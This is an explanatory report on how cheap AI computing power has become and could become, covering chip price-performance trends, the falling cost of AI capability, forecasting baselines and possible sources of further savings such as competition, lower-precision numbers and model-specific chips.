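# Far cheaper computing power: what a surplus would do to AI timelines and to who can build powerful AI

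## What compute is and four ways it can become cheap

In artificial intelligence (AI), "compute" means the computing work that goes into developing or running a system, and by extension the chips that do it. Compute is usually the largest expense. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending at leading AI companies with a known breakdown, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, known as AI timelines, therefore depend partly on how fast forecasters expect compute to get cheaper. There would be a compute surplus if a given budget bought much more usable compute than they had assumed.

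### Chips and operations

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers designed to draw video-game images, a job that also splits into small calculations that can run at the same time. Nvidia sells most of the AI computing capacity in use. Its H100, from 2022, is the chip that others are usually compared with, and its newer Blackwell chips include the B200 and B300.

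A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Real jobs run well below the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of peak for the main stage of training on a chip closely related to the H100.

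According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate produced the model Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP. H100s running at 35% of peak speed would need about 400 million chip-hours to do that, or five and a half months with 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu use, the run would cost about $800 million. If the rent halved, the same run would cost $400 million, or $800 million would pay for a run twice as large.

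Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is somewhat crude because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that work through long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured only in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

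### Training, experiments and inference

Training compute is the compute used to build a model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the main stage of training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens and predicts what comes next. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next predictions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a common rule that counts six operations per parameter per token. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs 6×10^24 FLOP.

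Inference compute runs the finished model each time it answers a user. Experimental compute covers research, including small trial runs, tests of ideas that mostly fail, the generation of artificial training data, and models that customers never see.

The final training run accounts for a small part of an AI company's spending on compute, though it is usually what people mean by "the cost of training a model". Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final training runs took 9.6%. For two much smaller Chinese companies that had just published their accounts, they put the share at 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the operations performed is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*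 (2026) finds that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. If final runs still took a tenth of the research and development half, they used roughly 5% of the total. Cheap compute would therefore affect AI progress largely by letting companies run more experiments and get more work out of their finished models.

### Why more compute has gone with better models

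With more operations, a developer can train a model with more parameters on more data, and both have reliably improved results. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in all. More chips per run, longer runs and better chips all contributed. Training costs rose by a factor of about 3.5 a year over the same period, so most of the growth came from spending more money, and cheaper computation contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year.

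Mertens and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in language models comes from compute. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and split the differences into the effects of compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's private know-how and the individual model. They attributed 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Across the sample, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

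That is a statistical split on one exam, and the sample ends before much of the recent progress in models that reason at length before answering. It is also consistent with skill mattering a lot. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Still, it is decent evidence that nobody in those years reached the top without a great deal of compute.

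The same study estimates that shared progress in methods between early 2023 and late 2024 cut the compute needed to reach a late-2024 model's score by a factor of 7.5. Forecasters account for such gains with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. With early 2023 as the base, a run of 10^25 FLOP in late 2024 counts as 7.5×10^25 FLOP.

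### Four things people call cheaper compute

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of how forecasters treat the subject, breaks effective compute into three factors:

$$E = S \times P \times A$$

Here *S* is the money spent, *P* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *A* is the gain from algorithms. News of "cheaper compute" can refer to a lasting rise in *P*, a temporary rise in *P*, a rise in *A*, or chips that somebody has already paid for. These four cases have different enough consequences that it is useful to distinguish them.

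**Chips that cost less to make or run for the work they do.** Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, by Epoch AI's figures. These savings last because engineers still know how to make the better chip and start the next design from it. The savings eventually reach everyone who buys or rents compute, though customers at the front of the queue get them first and the biggest spenders gain the most extra operations.

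In **a glut**, chips cost as much to make as before, but owners cut their prices because they have capacity they cannot otherwise rent out. SpaceX, which rents out part of its data centres, may be an early example. In November 2026, it lowered its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese report on research by the firm SemiAnalysis.

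It is too early to call this a glut. Compute was so scarce for most of 2026 that rents for four-year-old H100s rose. In November, contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10%, their first monthly drop. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) attributes the fall to new supply. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX rents out computing power and is also seeking to rent it, said that large clusters with fast connections were still getting more expensive.

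A glut ends when demand catches up or when owners stop building. While it lasts, it helps renters without long contracts, typically younger companies, at the owners' expense. It also adds less to the world's compute than you might expect from the lower price, because lower rents add computing only when they put idle chips to work. When the chips would have been busy anyway, lower rents just move money from owners to renters.

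**Algorithms that need fewer operations.** Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed to train such a model fell 50-fold over about two years. Better software can also increase a chip's output when it runs a trained model. In a test by SemiAnalysis, three software techniques together raised the output of a B300 from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000, with the same model and hardware.

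This kind of knowledge does not wear out, so the saving is as durable as one from a better chip, and it can spread much faster because nobody has to build a factory. Whether it spreads depends on who knows the method. Mertens and colleagues attribute the fall in compute for small models about equally to shared advances and to techniques that individual companies kept secret. A secret technique helps only its owner until somebody leaks or rediscovers it.

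**Compute can already be there when a new method arrives.** Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). When language models became popular, manufacturers could redirect an existing industry. This example fits only loosely, because nobody could have gathered gamers' chips into one training run, and the factories mattered more than the chips already made. OpenAI offers a closer hypothetical example. It had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If its researchers had found a much better training method then, they could have started using it on those chips without waiting for new ones.

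Forecasters call such a stock a hardware overhang. It gives a fast, one-time benefit to whoever has both the chips and the method. This can happen without any fall in prices. A valuable new use for existing chips should raise their rental prices, so someone watching only the rental market could mistake this kind of abundance for a shortage.

Several of these changes can happen together, and their effects then multiply. Chips that do twice as much per dollar and algorithms that need a third of the operations give six times the effective compute per dollar. The price of an AI answer of a given quality already reflects better chips, better algorithms and any discount the seller offers. Treating a fall in that price as a fall in the cost of chips, and then adding a separate allowance for algorithms, counts the algorithms twice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of how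 fast the price falls, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the method.

Any real saving also has two effects. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more actors can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys a higher level. In its illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first, and a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, after efficiency has improved further. By then the large investor's budget buys higher performance, so the smaller company has only matched the leader's earlier level.

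### Cheaper than whose forecast

Compute gets cheaper in most years, and forecasters know this, so "far cheaper than expected" has to mean that a dollar buys far more compute on a given date than a named forecast predicted.

A 2020 model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years before eventually levelling off, which means a 16-fold improvement over ten years. If a dollar in 2030 buys 16 times as much compute as it did in 2020, compute will be very cheap by 2020 standards, but there will be no surplus relative to Cotra's forecast. A tenfold surplus would require a dollar to buy 160 times as much. Small differences in the rate of improvement take years to produce a surplus that large. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, clearly faster than Cotra's rate, yet three years of such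 growth would yield only about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar as her forecast.

The comparison with a forecast has to include the same factors on both sides. Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms will halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, so a better method that arrives on schedule is already in the forecast. Compute could also be very expensive and still be cheaper than a pessimistic forecaster had predicted.

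The consequences of cheaper compute depend on five questions, and the answer to each can reduce the effect suggested by the one before. How large is the saving compared with a stated forecast? Is it real and lasting, or a discount that will end within a year? How much of the extra compute can anyone use, given the electricity and buildings that chips need? (If the price of a chip falls tenfold but there is power for only twice as many chips, usable compute can only double.) How many years sooner would the usable part bring more capable AI? Which companies and governments would gain from it, given that some already hold most of the chips?

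## How fast compute has been getting cheaper: setting the baseline

Measuring a saving against a forecast requires a price, the rate at which that price has been changing, and a date. The choice of price matters most. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from about 10% a year to a factor of 13 a year, largely because they are based on different prices.

### Three prices that people confuse

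For a chip buyer, the price per operation is the chip's cost divided by its speed, which is the inverse of price-performance. It is the right price for a hardware baseline because it most closely reflects what engineers and factories have achieved.

Renters pay by the chip-hour, and the rent has to cover the chip, electricity, the building, the rest of the server and the owner's profit. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, which is 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous use, compared with a rent of around $2 an hour. Rents also move with supply and demand, which is how H100 rents could rise in 2026 while new chips kept improving. The amount of computing in a chip-hour also varies by chip. If a new chip rents for twice as much as an old one and does three times the work, each operation costs a third less.

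AI users care about a third price, the cost of getting a model to do a task to a given standard, such as scoring 75% on a particular exam. This cost falls much faster than the price of an operation, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations the task needs.

### What a dollar of chips buys

For chips bought, the most useful series comes from Epoch AI. It covers 24 chips, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon, in every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips sold and divides by what they cost:

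$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i s_i \, n_i}{\sum_i p_i \, n_i}$$

Here *s* is the speed of chip *i*, *n* is the number sold in the quarter and *p* is the price in constant 2025 dollars. The average therefore weights each chip by the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent about $60 billion. More than half went on Nvidia's GB300, which does 2.3 times as much computation per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The average for all chips was also about 2.3.

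The performance a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49% a year over the twelve quarters, based on an exponential trend (90% interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year.

Most of this gain came from a new generation of chips, and little came from price cuts. Epoch AI puts the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so after inflation, a buyer who stuck with it got about 25% more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2023. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while the H100 and the similar H200 made up most of the spending, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

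Twelve quarters of data with only one change of chip generation are a weak basis for a trend. If the pace up to mid-2024 continued for three years, a dollar would buy 1.2 times as much compute, compared with eight times as much at the pace since then. The fitting method also matters, since a line through only the first and last quarters rises by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's interval comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so it accounts for noise in the data but not for the chance that the next generation of chips arrives late or improves less than expected.

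In an earlier study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For the 26 GPU models that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work, it doubled every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the same 2.1-year figure. These estimates are the source of the familiar "doubling about every two years", which equals growth of roughly 40% a year and is within the range of the newer estimate.

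Epoch AI preferred the slower figure at the time. It suspected that the faster figure for machine-learning chips partly reflected researchers switching to better chips rather than advances in the technology. The same objection applies to the 2026 series, which counts any shift in spending towards better chips as progress.

On the other hand, the older studies measured speed with 32-bit numbers, while chip designers have recently put much of their effort into the shorter numbers that AI mostly uses. Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips provides a rough check on the 49% rate. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, which over nine years is again a gain of about 49% a year. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that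 the 49% rate is not just a result of the Blackwell jump. Epoch AI still gave that rate in November 2026. It is a reasonable central estimate, with the older 33% to 40% as a cautious alternative.

### Where these figures can mislead

All of these estimates use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which real jobs do not reach. If chips always run at the same fraction of peak, such as 40%, the performance people actually get per dollar also grows by 49% a year. But if that fraction fell from 40% to 30% over three years, a 3.3-fold gain in peak performance per dollar would be a 2.5-fold gain in practice.

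Memory could cause such a slip. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, which just fits on an H100. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data, as 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, at two operations per parameter, would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak 8-bit speed. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would not produce the token any sooner. Operators get around this, up to a point, by serving many users at once, so that each read of the parameters produces a token for every user.

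In Epoch AI's 2023 data, chips' arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, chips would calculate about 20 times as fast after a decade but read data only about 5 times as fast. Epoch AI's more recent figure for memory bandwidth, 4.1-fold growth a year, is much higher because it measures the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, which rises when companies ship more chips even if no chip gets better.

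Peak speed can also understate progress. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to chip sales and finds that capacity for AI agents grew faster than 8-bit capacity, as mentioned earlier. Both figures describe the same chips, so recent chips must have improved at running agents by more than their peak speed implies. The 49% may therefore be too low for agents at the moment.

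Another error is to compare chip speeds measured in different number formats. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with an H100's 8-bit speed overstates the improvement by a factor of about two. The error can be much larger if the old chip's speed is for 32-bit numbers. Among the AI chips in Epoch AI's 2023 data, moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit units raised speed by average factors of about 8, 13 and 18 respectively.

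These gains are real whenever a model works as well with coarser numbers. But designers have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and have few left to remove, so it would be a mistake to extend that part of the trend far into the future. Epoch AI's 2026 series avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives the H100 practically the same score in either format. This is cautious, since a customer whose model runs well with 8-bit numbers does get twice as many operations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit speed, so it leaves out much of what designers have done to make chips better at AI.

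The 2026 series also mixes two kinds of price. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres, so for these Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and about two and a half times the GB300's. An outside buyer would probably pay more for it than Google does.

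So far this has affected the level of the series more than its growth. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose by about 46% a year for Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 alone, compared with 40% for all chips. It could matter more later. If half the money now spent on GB300s went to TPU v6e chips instead, that part of the average would rise by about 75% without any technical advance.

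### What a given level of AI costs

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most careful attempt to separate the causes of the falling price of AI capability. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a price-comparison site, using the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of running a whole test. That cost matters because newer models are often cheaper per token but use far more tokens.

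The tests were GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). For each, they fitted this equation:

$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 \, t$$

The logit, ln(*y*/(1−*y*)) for a score *y*, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score, so a value of −1.67 means that the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, a year. The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible customer would not choose it.

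Among the models that remained, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). The paper's summary figure is 5 to 10 times a year. The software estimate was similar at 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, the low end of which would mean prices were rising.

To remove the effect of competition, the paper looks separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many firms can offer the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of computing. Prices for these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. The paper then divides these figures by 1.43, the factor it uses for yearly hardware improvement, and attributes the rest to algorithms. The 5.3-fold fall on GPQA-Diamond thus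 splits into factors of about 1.15 for competition, 1.43 for hardware and 3.2 for algorithms. On the mathematics test, the factors are about 2.5 for competition and 3.3 for algorithms.

The hardware factor looks slightly too high for its source, a 2024 Epoch AI estimate based on the price of whole servers. The factor is based on the cost of a given performance falling by 30% a year, which is a gain in performance per dollar of about 1.4 times. But the source's title gives a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. With 1.3, algorithms would contribute about 3.6. With Epoch AI's newer factor of 1.49, they would contribute about 3.1. "Around 3" is still a fair summary in both cases, and other forecasters have begun to build on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the GPQA-Diamond figure half the weight in its combined estimate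 of efficiency progress.

It is still whatever remains after the other two factors, so it includes better training data, different model designs and anything else those factors don't capture. It also depends heavily on including only the best-value models. When every open-weight model is included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes no fall. The price decline also varied with performance, from 1.7-fold a year for models in the lowest band of scores on that test to 31-fold in the highest.

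Other studies report different overall rates, mostly because they measure slightly different things. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and finds that it has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), says this is about six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and finds much smaller declines.

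| Study | What it follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | The same model from month to month | 1.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for the model's quality | 2.1-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A fixed GPQA-Diamond score, all models | 3.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | A fixed score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |

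Estimates of the price decline are fairly consistently larger in studies that focus more on the best deal available. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model probably sees prices fall about tenfold a year, while someone who stays with one model sees almost no decline. Zhu also finds that leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts the 2.1-fold estimate by two-thirds of its size on a log scale, so none of these estimates should be treated as very precise.

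Customers can spend more even though a fixed level of AI quickly gets cheaper. Zhu finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the most capable model of the day on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

### Working out the baseline

For a hardware surprise, the calculation needs only a growth rate *g* and a number of years *t*:

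$$\text{surplus} = \frac{\text{operations per dollar on the later date}}{\text{operations per dollar today} \times (1+g)^t}$$

At 49% a year, a dollar buys 1.49³ = 3.3 times as much computing after three years. Compute that is "ten times cheaper than expected" in December 2029 therefore has to be 33 times cheaper than in December 2026. People often compare with today's price instead, which overstates the surplus by a factor of about three, because compute ten times cheaper than today would be only about three times cheaper than expected.

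| Yearly growth | Expected gain per dollar after three years | "Ten times cheaper than expected", compared with today | Surplus if compute is ten times cheaper than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the older long-run rate) | 2.3 | 23 | 4.3 |
| 36% (low end of the interval) | 2.5 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 49% (central estimate) | 3.3 | 33 | 3.0 |
| 66% (high end of the interval) | 4.6 | 46 | 2.2 |

The training run from the previous section would cost about $800 million at $2 per chip-hour. If rents follow the price of an operation, the same run should cost about $240 million in three years without a surplus, with an interval of $175 million to $320 million. A tenfold surplus would reduce the $240 million to $24 million.

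Over three years, the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 1.8, so a claimed surplus of 1.5 times could be an ordinary error in the baseline. Over ten years, a dollar would buy 22 times as much compute at 36% a year and 159 times as much at 66%, a sevenfold difference. A forecast for the late 2030s could therefore be several times too high or too low even if nothing unusual happens to chips.

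Today's prices may also be a poor baseline. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, and prices for the fast memory in AI chips jumped in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply. If chip buyers now get less compute per dollar than the trend implies, a return to the trend would feel like a surplus to them, but not to a forecaster who had used the trend all along.

The price of AI capability needs a separate baseline because it has been falling much faster than the price of computing power. If the price of reaching a given test score keeps falling about 4.6-fold a year, as it did for the best-value open-weight models, it will drop roughly 100-fold in three years. A prediction that AI will be 100 times cheaper by the end of 2029 therefore only extends the existing trend. A tenfold hardware surplus on top of that trend would make AI about 1,000 times cheaper.

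## Where a large fall in cost could come from

A saving cannot be larger than the cost it removes, so the first question is what buyers pay for. Large buyers mostly order AI chips by the rack, a cabinet of chips wired together to work as one machine. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) puts the price of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips at just under $5.0 million for a small buyer, based on purchase orders. The chip modules account for about $3.4 million of that, or $47,000 each.

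Nvidia pays far less to have them made. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* looks at a close relative of the GB300's chip. Of the $6,400, $2,900 goes on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and $900 on the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Packaging, which joins the two, costs $1,100, and units that fail during packaging add about $1,000. The GB300's chip has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 192. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, that would bring the production cost to roughly $8,200, which gives this breakdown of the rack:

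| Part of a GB300 rack | Approximate cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on the AI chips | $310,000 | 6% |
| Packaging, including failed units | $180,000 | 4% |
| Logic dies | $65,000 | 1% |
| Other parts of the chip modules | $35,000 | 1% |
| Nvidia's margin on the chip modules | $2.8 million | 56% |
| Host processors, network cards and trays | $950,000 | 19% |
| Switches that link the 72 chips | $250,000 | 5% |
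| Power supply, cooling, cabling and assembly | $400,000 | 8% |

The margin row covers Nvidia's research as well as its profit, and the rows for processors, network cards and switches also include some margin. Large buyers also get better prices. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that big cloud companies pay about $4 million for this rack and $7.8 million for its successor, Vera Rubin.

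Memory accounts for about $2 million of the Vera Rubin price, but reports disagree about what that covers. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* includes the memory on the AI chips. Tom's Hardware attributes the figure to the ordinary memory and storage elsewhere in the rack.

### Competition for Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold. Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If competition pushed the margin from $m_0$ down to $m_1$ and production costs stayed the same, prices would fall by a factor of

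$$\frac{1-m_1}{1-m_0}$$

A 50% margin would halve the price of the same products. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include its research, were another 8% of revenue. A price that covered only production and those expenses would be about a third of today's, and no supplier could charge less than that for long unless it made its chips more cheaply than Nvidia does.

Some of Nvidia's rivals already seem to offer more performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's figures, where an H100 scores 1, Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.33, Amazon's Trainium2 4.38 and Google's TPU v6e 5.88. But only Nvidia's score is based on a price that includes the chip designer's margin. If Google sold the TPU v6e at a 60% gross margin, its score would fall to 2.35, about the same as the GB300's. A 47% margin would bring Trainium2 down to the same level. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's margin on the B200 chip alone at about 80%, and if the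 same holds for the GB300, its score at production cost would be nearly 12. Most of the measured gap therefore comes from the designer's margin, which Google and Amazon already avoid paying on the chips they design for themselves.

Other buyers are trying to cut costs by using alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts of computing capacity under contract to OpenAI, of which 16 will use chips from AMD or a custom design made with Broadcom. Much of that capacity does not exist yet. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) advertises up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the leading competitor, which would be a modest saving even if customers confirmed it. Nvidia's margin was higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company expects its margin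 to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, but more expensive parts could explain that as easily as lower prices.

Cheaper servers also leave the other costs of a data centre unchanged. Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The total would fall by a factor of 1.4 if servers cost half as much, 1.7 if they cost a third as much, and only 2.5 if they were free. Methods that get more work out of each rack do not have this limit, because they also spread the cost of the building and the electricity over more work.

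Renters may pay a second margin, to the chip's owner. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 costs its owner $2.56 to $2.88 per hour of use if it is busy 80% to 90% of the time, while list rents for the older GB200 were around $10.50 an hour. Long contracts cost much less than list price, so few large customers pay the full difference.

Competition could plausibly make chips 2 to 3 times cheaper for outside buyers within one to three years, if rival chips become available in large quantities.

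### Fewer bits per number

A chip that works with shorter numbers can fit more multipliers into the same silicon and has fewer bits to fetch from memory. Dropbox's *How low-bit inference enables efficient AI* finds that halving the number of bits often roughly doubles a chip's output. An operator who still runs models with 8-bit numbers could therefore roughly halve its computing costs by moving to 4 bits on chips already on sale. Epoch AI's 49% trend leaves out such gains, so this saving would come on top of it.

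After that, the gains get smaller. Nvidia's new Rubin chips have a format that stores each parameter in 3 bits, which select one of eight values from a small table shared by 512 parameters. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its parameters would take up about 1,090 gigabytes in this format, including the tables, compared with 1,490 in a common 4-bit format. This cuts storage by a factor of 1.4 but doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because the chip turns the values back into 8-bit numbers before multiplying.

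Using fewer bits per number also makes models worse at some point. The chip startup Taalas acknowledges that its mix of 3-bit and 6-bit parameters lowered the quality of the model it used, and it is moving to 4 bits. Training with fewer bits is even harder, because training adds up many tiny adjustments that rounding can wipe out. A twofold gain is a fair estimate for inference over the next year or two, and a threefold gain would probably require new ways of choosing which parameters can use fewer bits.

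### Chips for one kind of model, or for one model

Nvidia's chips can run almost any AI model, but they must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. Taalas removes that step by building the parameters into the chip's transistors. Its test chip, HC1, runs one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas claims that HC1 produces almost 17,000 tokens a second, 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, using a tenth of the power.

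heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* tried the public demonstration and got almost 16,000 tokens a second, so the speed is real. But the figure of 73 times compares how fast one user gets an answer, and a GPU is cheapest to run when it serves many users at once. A commenter in the online discussion *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)* cites an Nvidia test in which an H200 produced 12,000 tokens a second in total with a slightly larger model. HC1 is about 1.4 times as fast as that.

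HC1 could still be much cheaper, because it needs no high-bandwidth memory. kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens, compared with the $0.10 that the chip company Cerebras charges for the same model. That is a 13-fold difference, but it compares a cost, for a chip with no announced price, to a price that customers actually pay.

Size is a bigger problem. HC1 needs 815 square millimetres of silicon, about as much as one of the B200's two dies, to hold 8 billion parameters. Taalas is aiming for about 20 billion on its second chip, so a model as large as Kimi K3 would take 140 of them. None of those chips could run the next model. Taalas says it has to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for a new model and can finish the design in about two months, but customers would still have to buy new chips. If they replaced the model every year, while a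 general-purpose chip would last four years, a tenfold saving on hardware would shrink to 2.5-fold.

The approach therefore suits small models used for the same job for years, such as transcribing speech, but it doesn't help with training. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to use its chips alongside GPUs, which seems a sensible way to divide the work.

Other startups specialise less narrowly. Etched, which is worth about $10 billion, makes chips that only do inference (Udinmwen, 2026, *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*). Fractile claims up to 25 times the speed at a tenth of the cost for its chip, which has built-in memory and should go on sale in 2027 (Hart, 2026, *Fractile's $720M Series C Funds UK AI Chip for 2027 Launch*).

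Gains claimed at launch, like these, tend to shrink in later comparisons. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave advertised Rubin as producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but they compared it with GB200 racks running 2025 software, at the speed per user where the gap was widest. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin's cost per token with that of the same GB200 racks running July 2026 software. Tokens from the GB200 cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at ordinary speeds and 3 times as much at high speeds.

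### Analog, optical, thermodynamic and reversible computing

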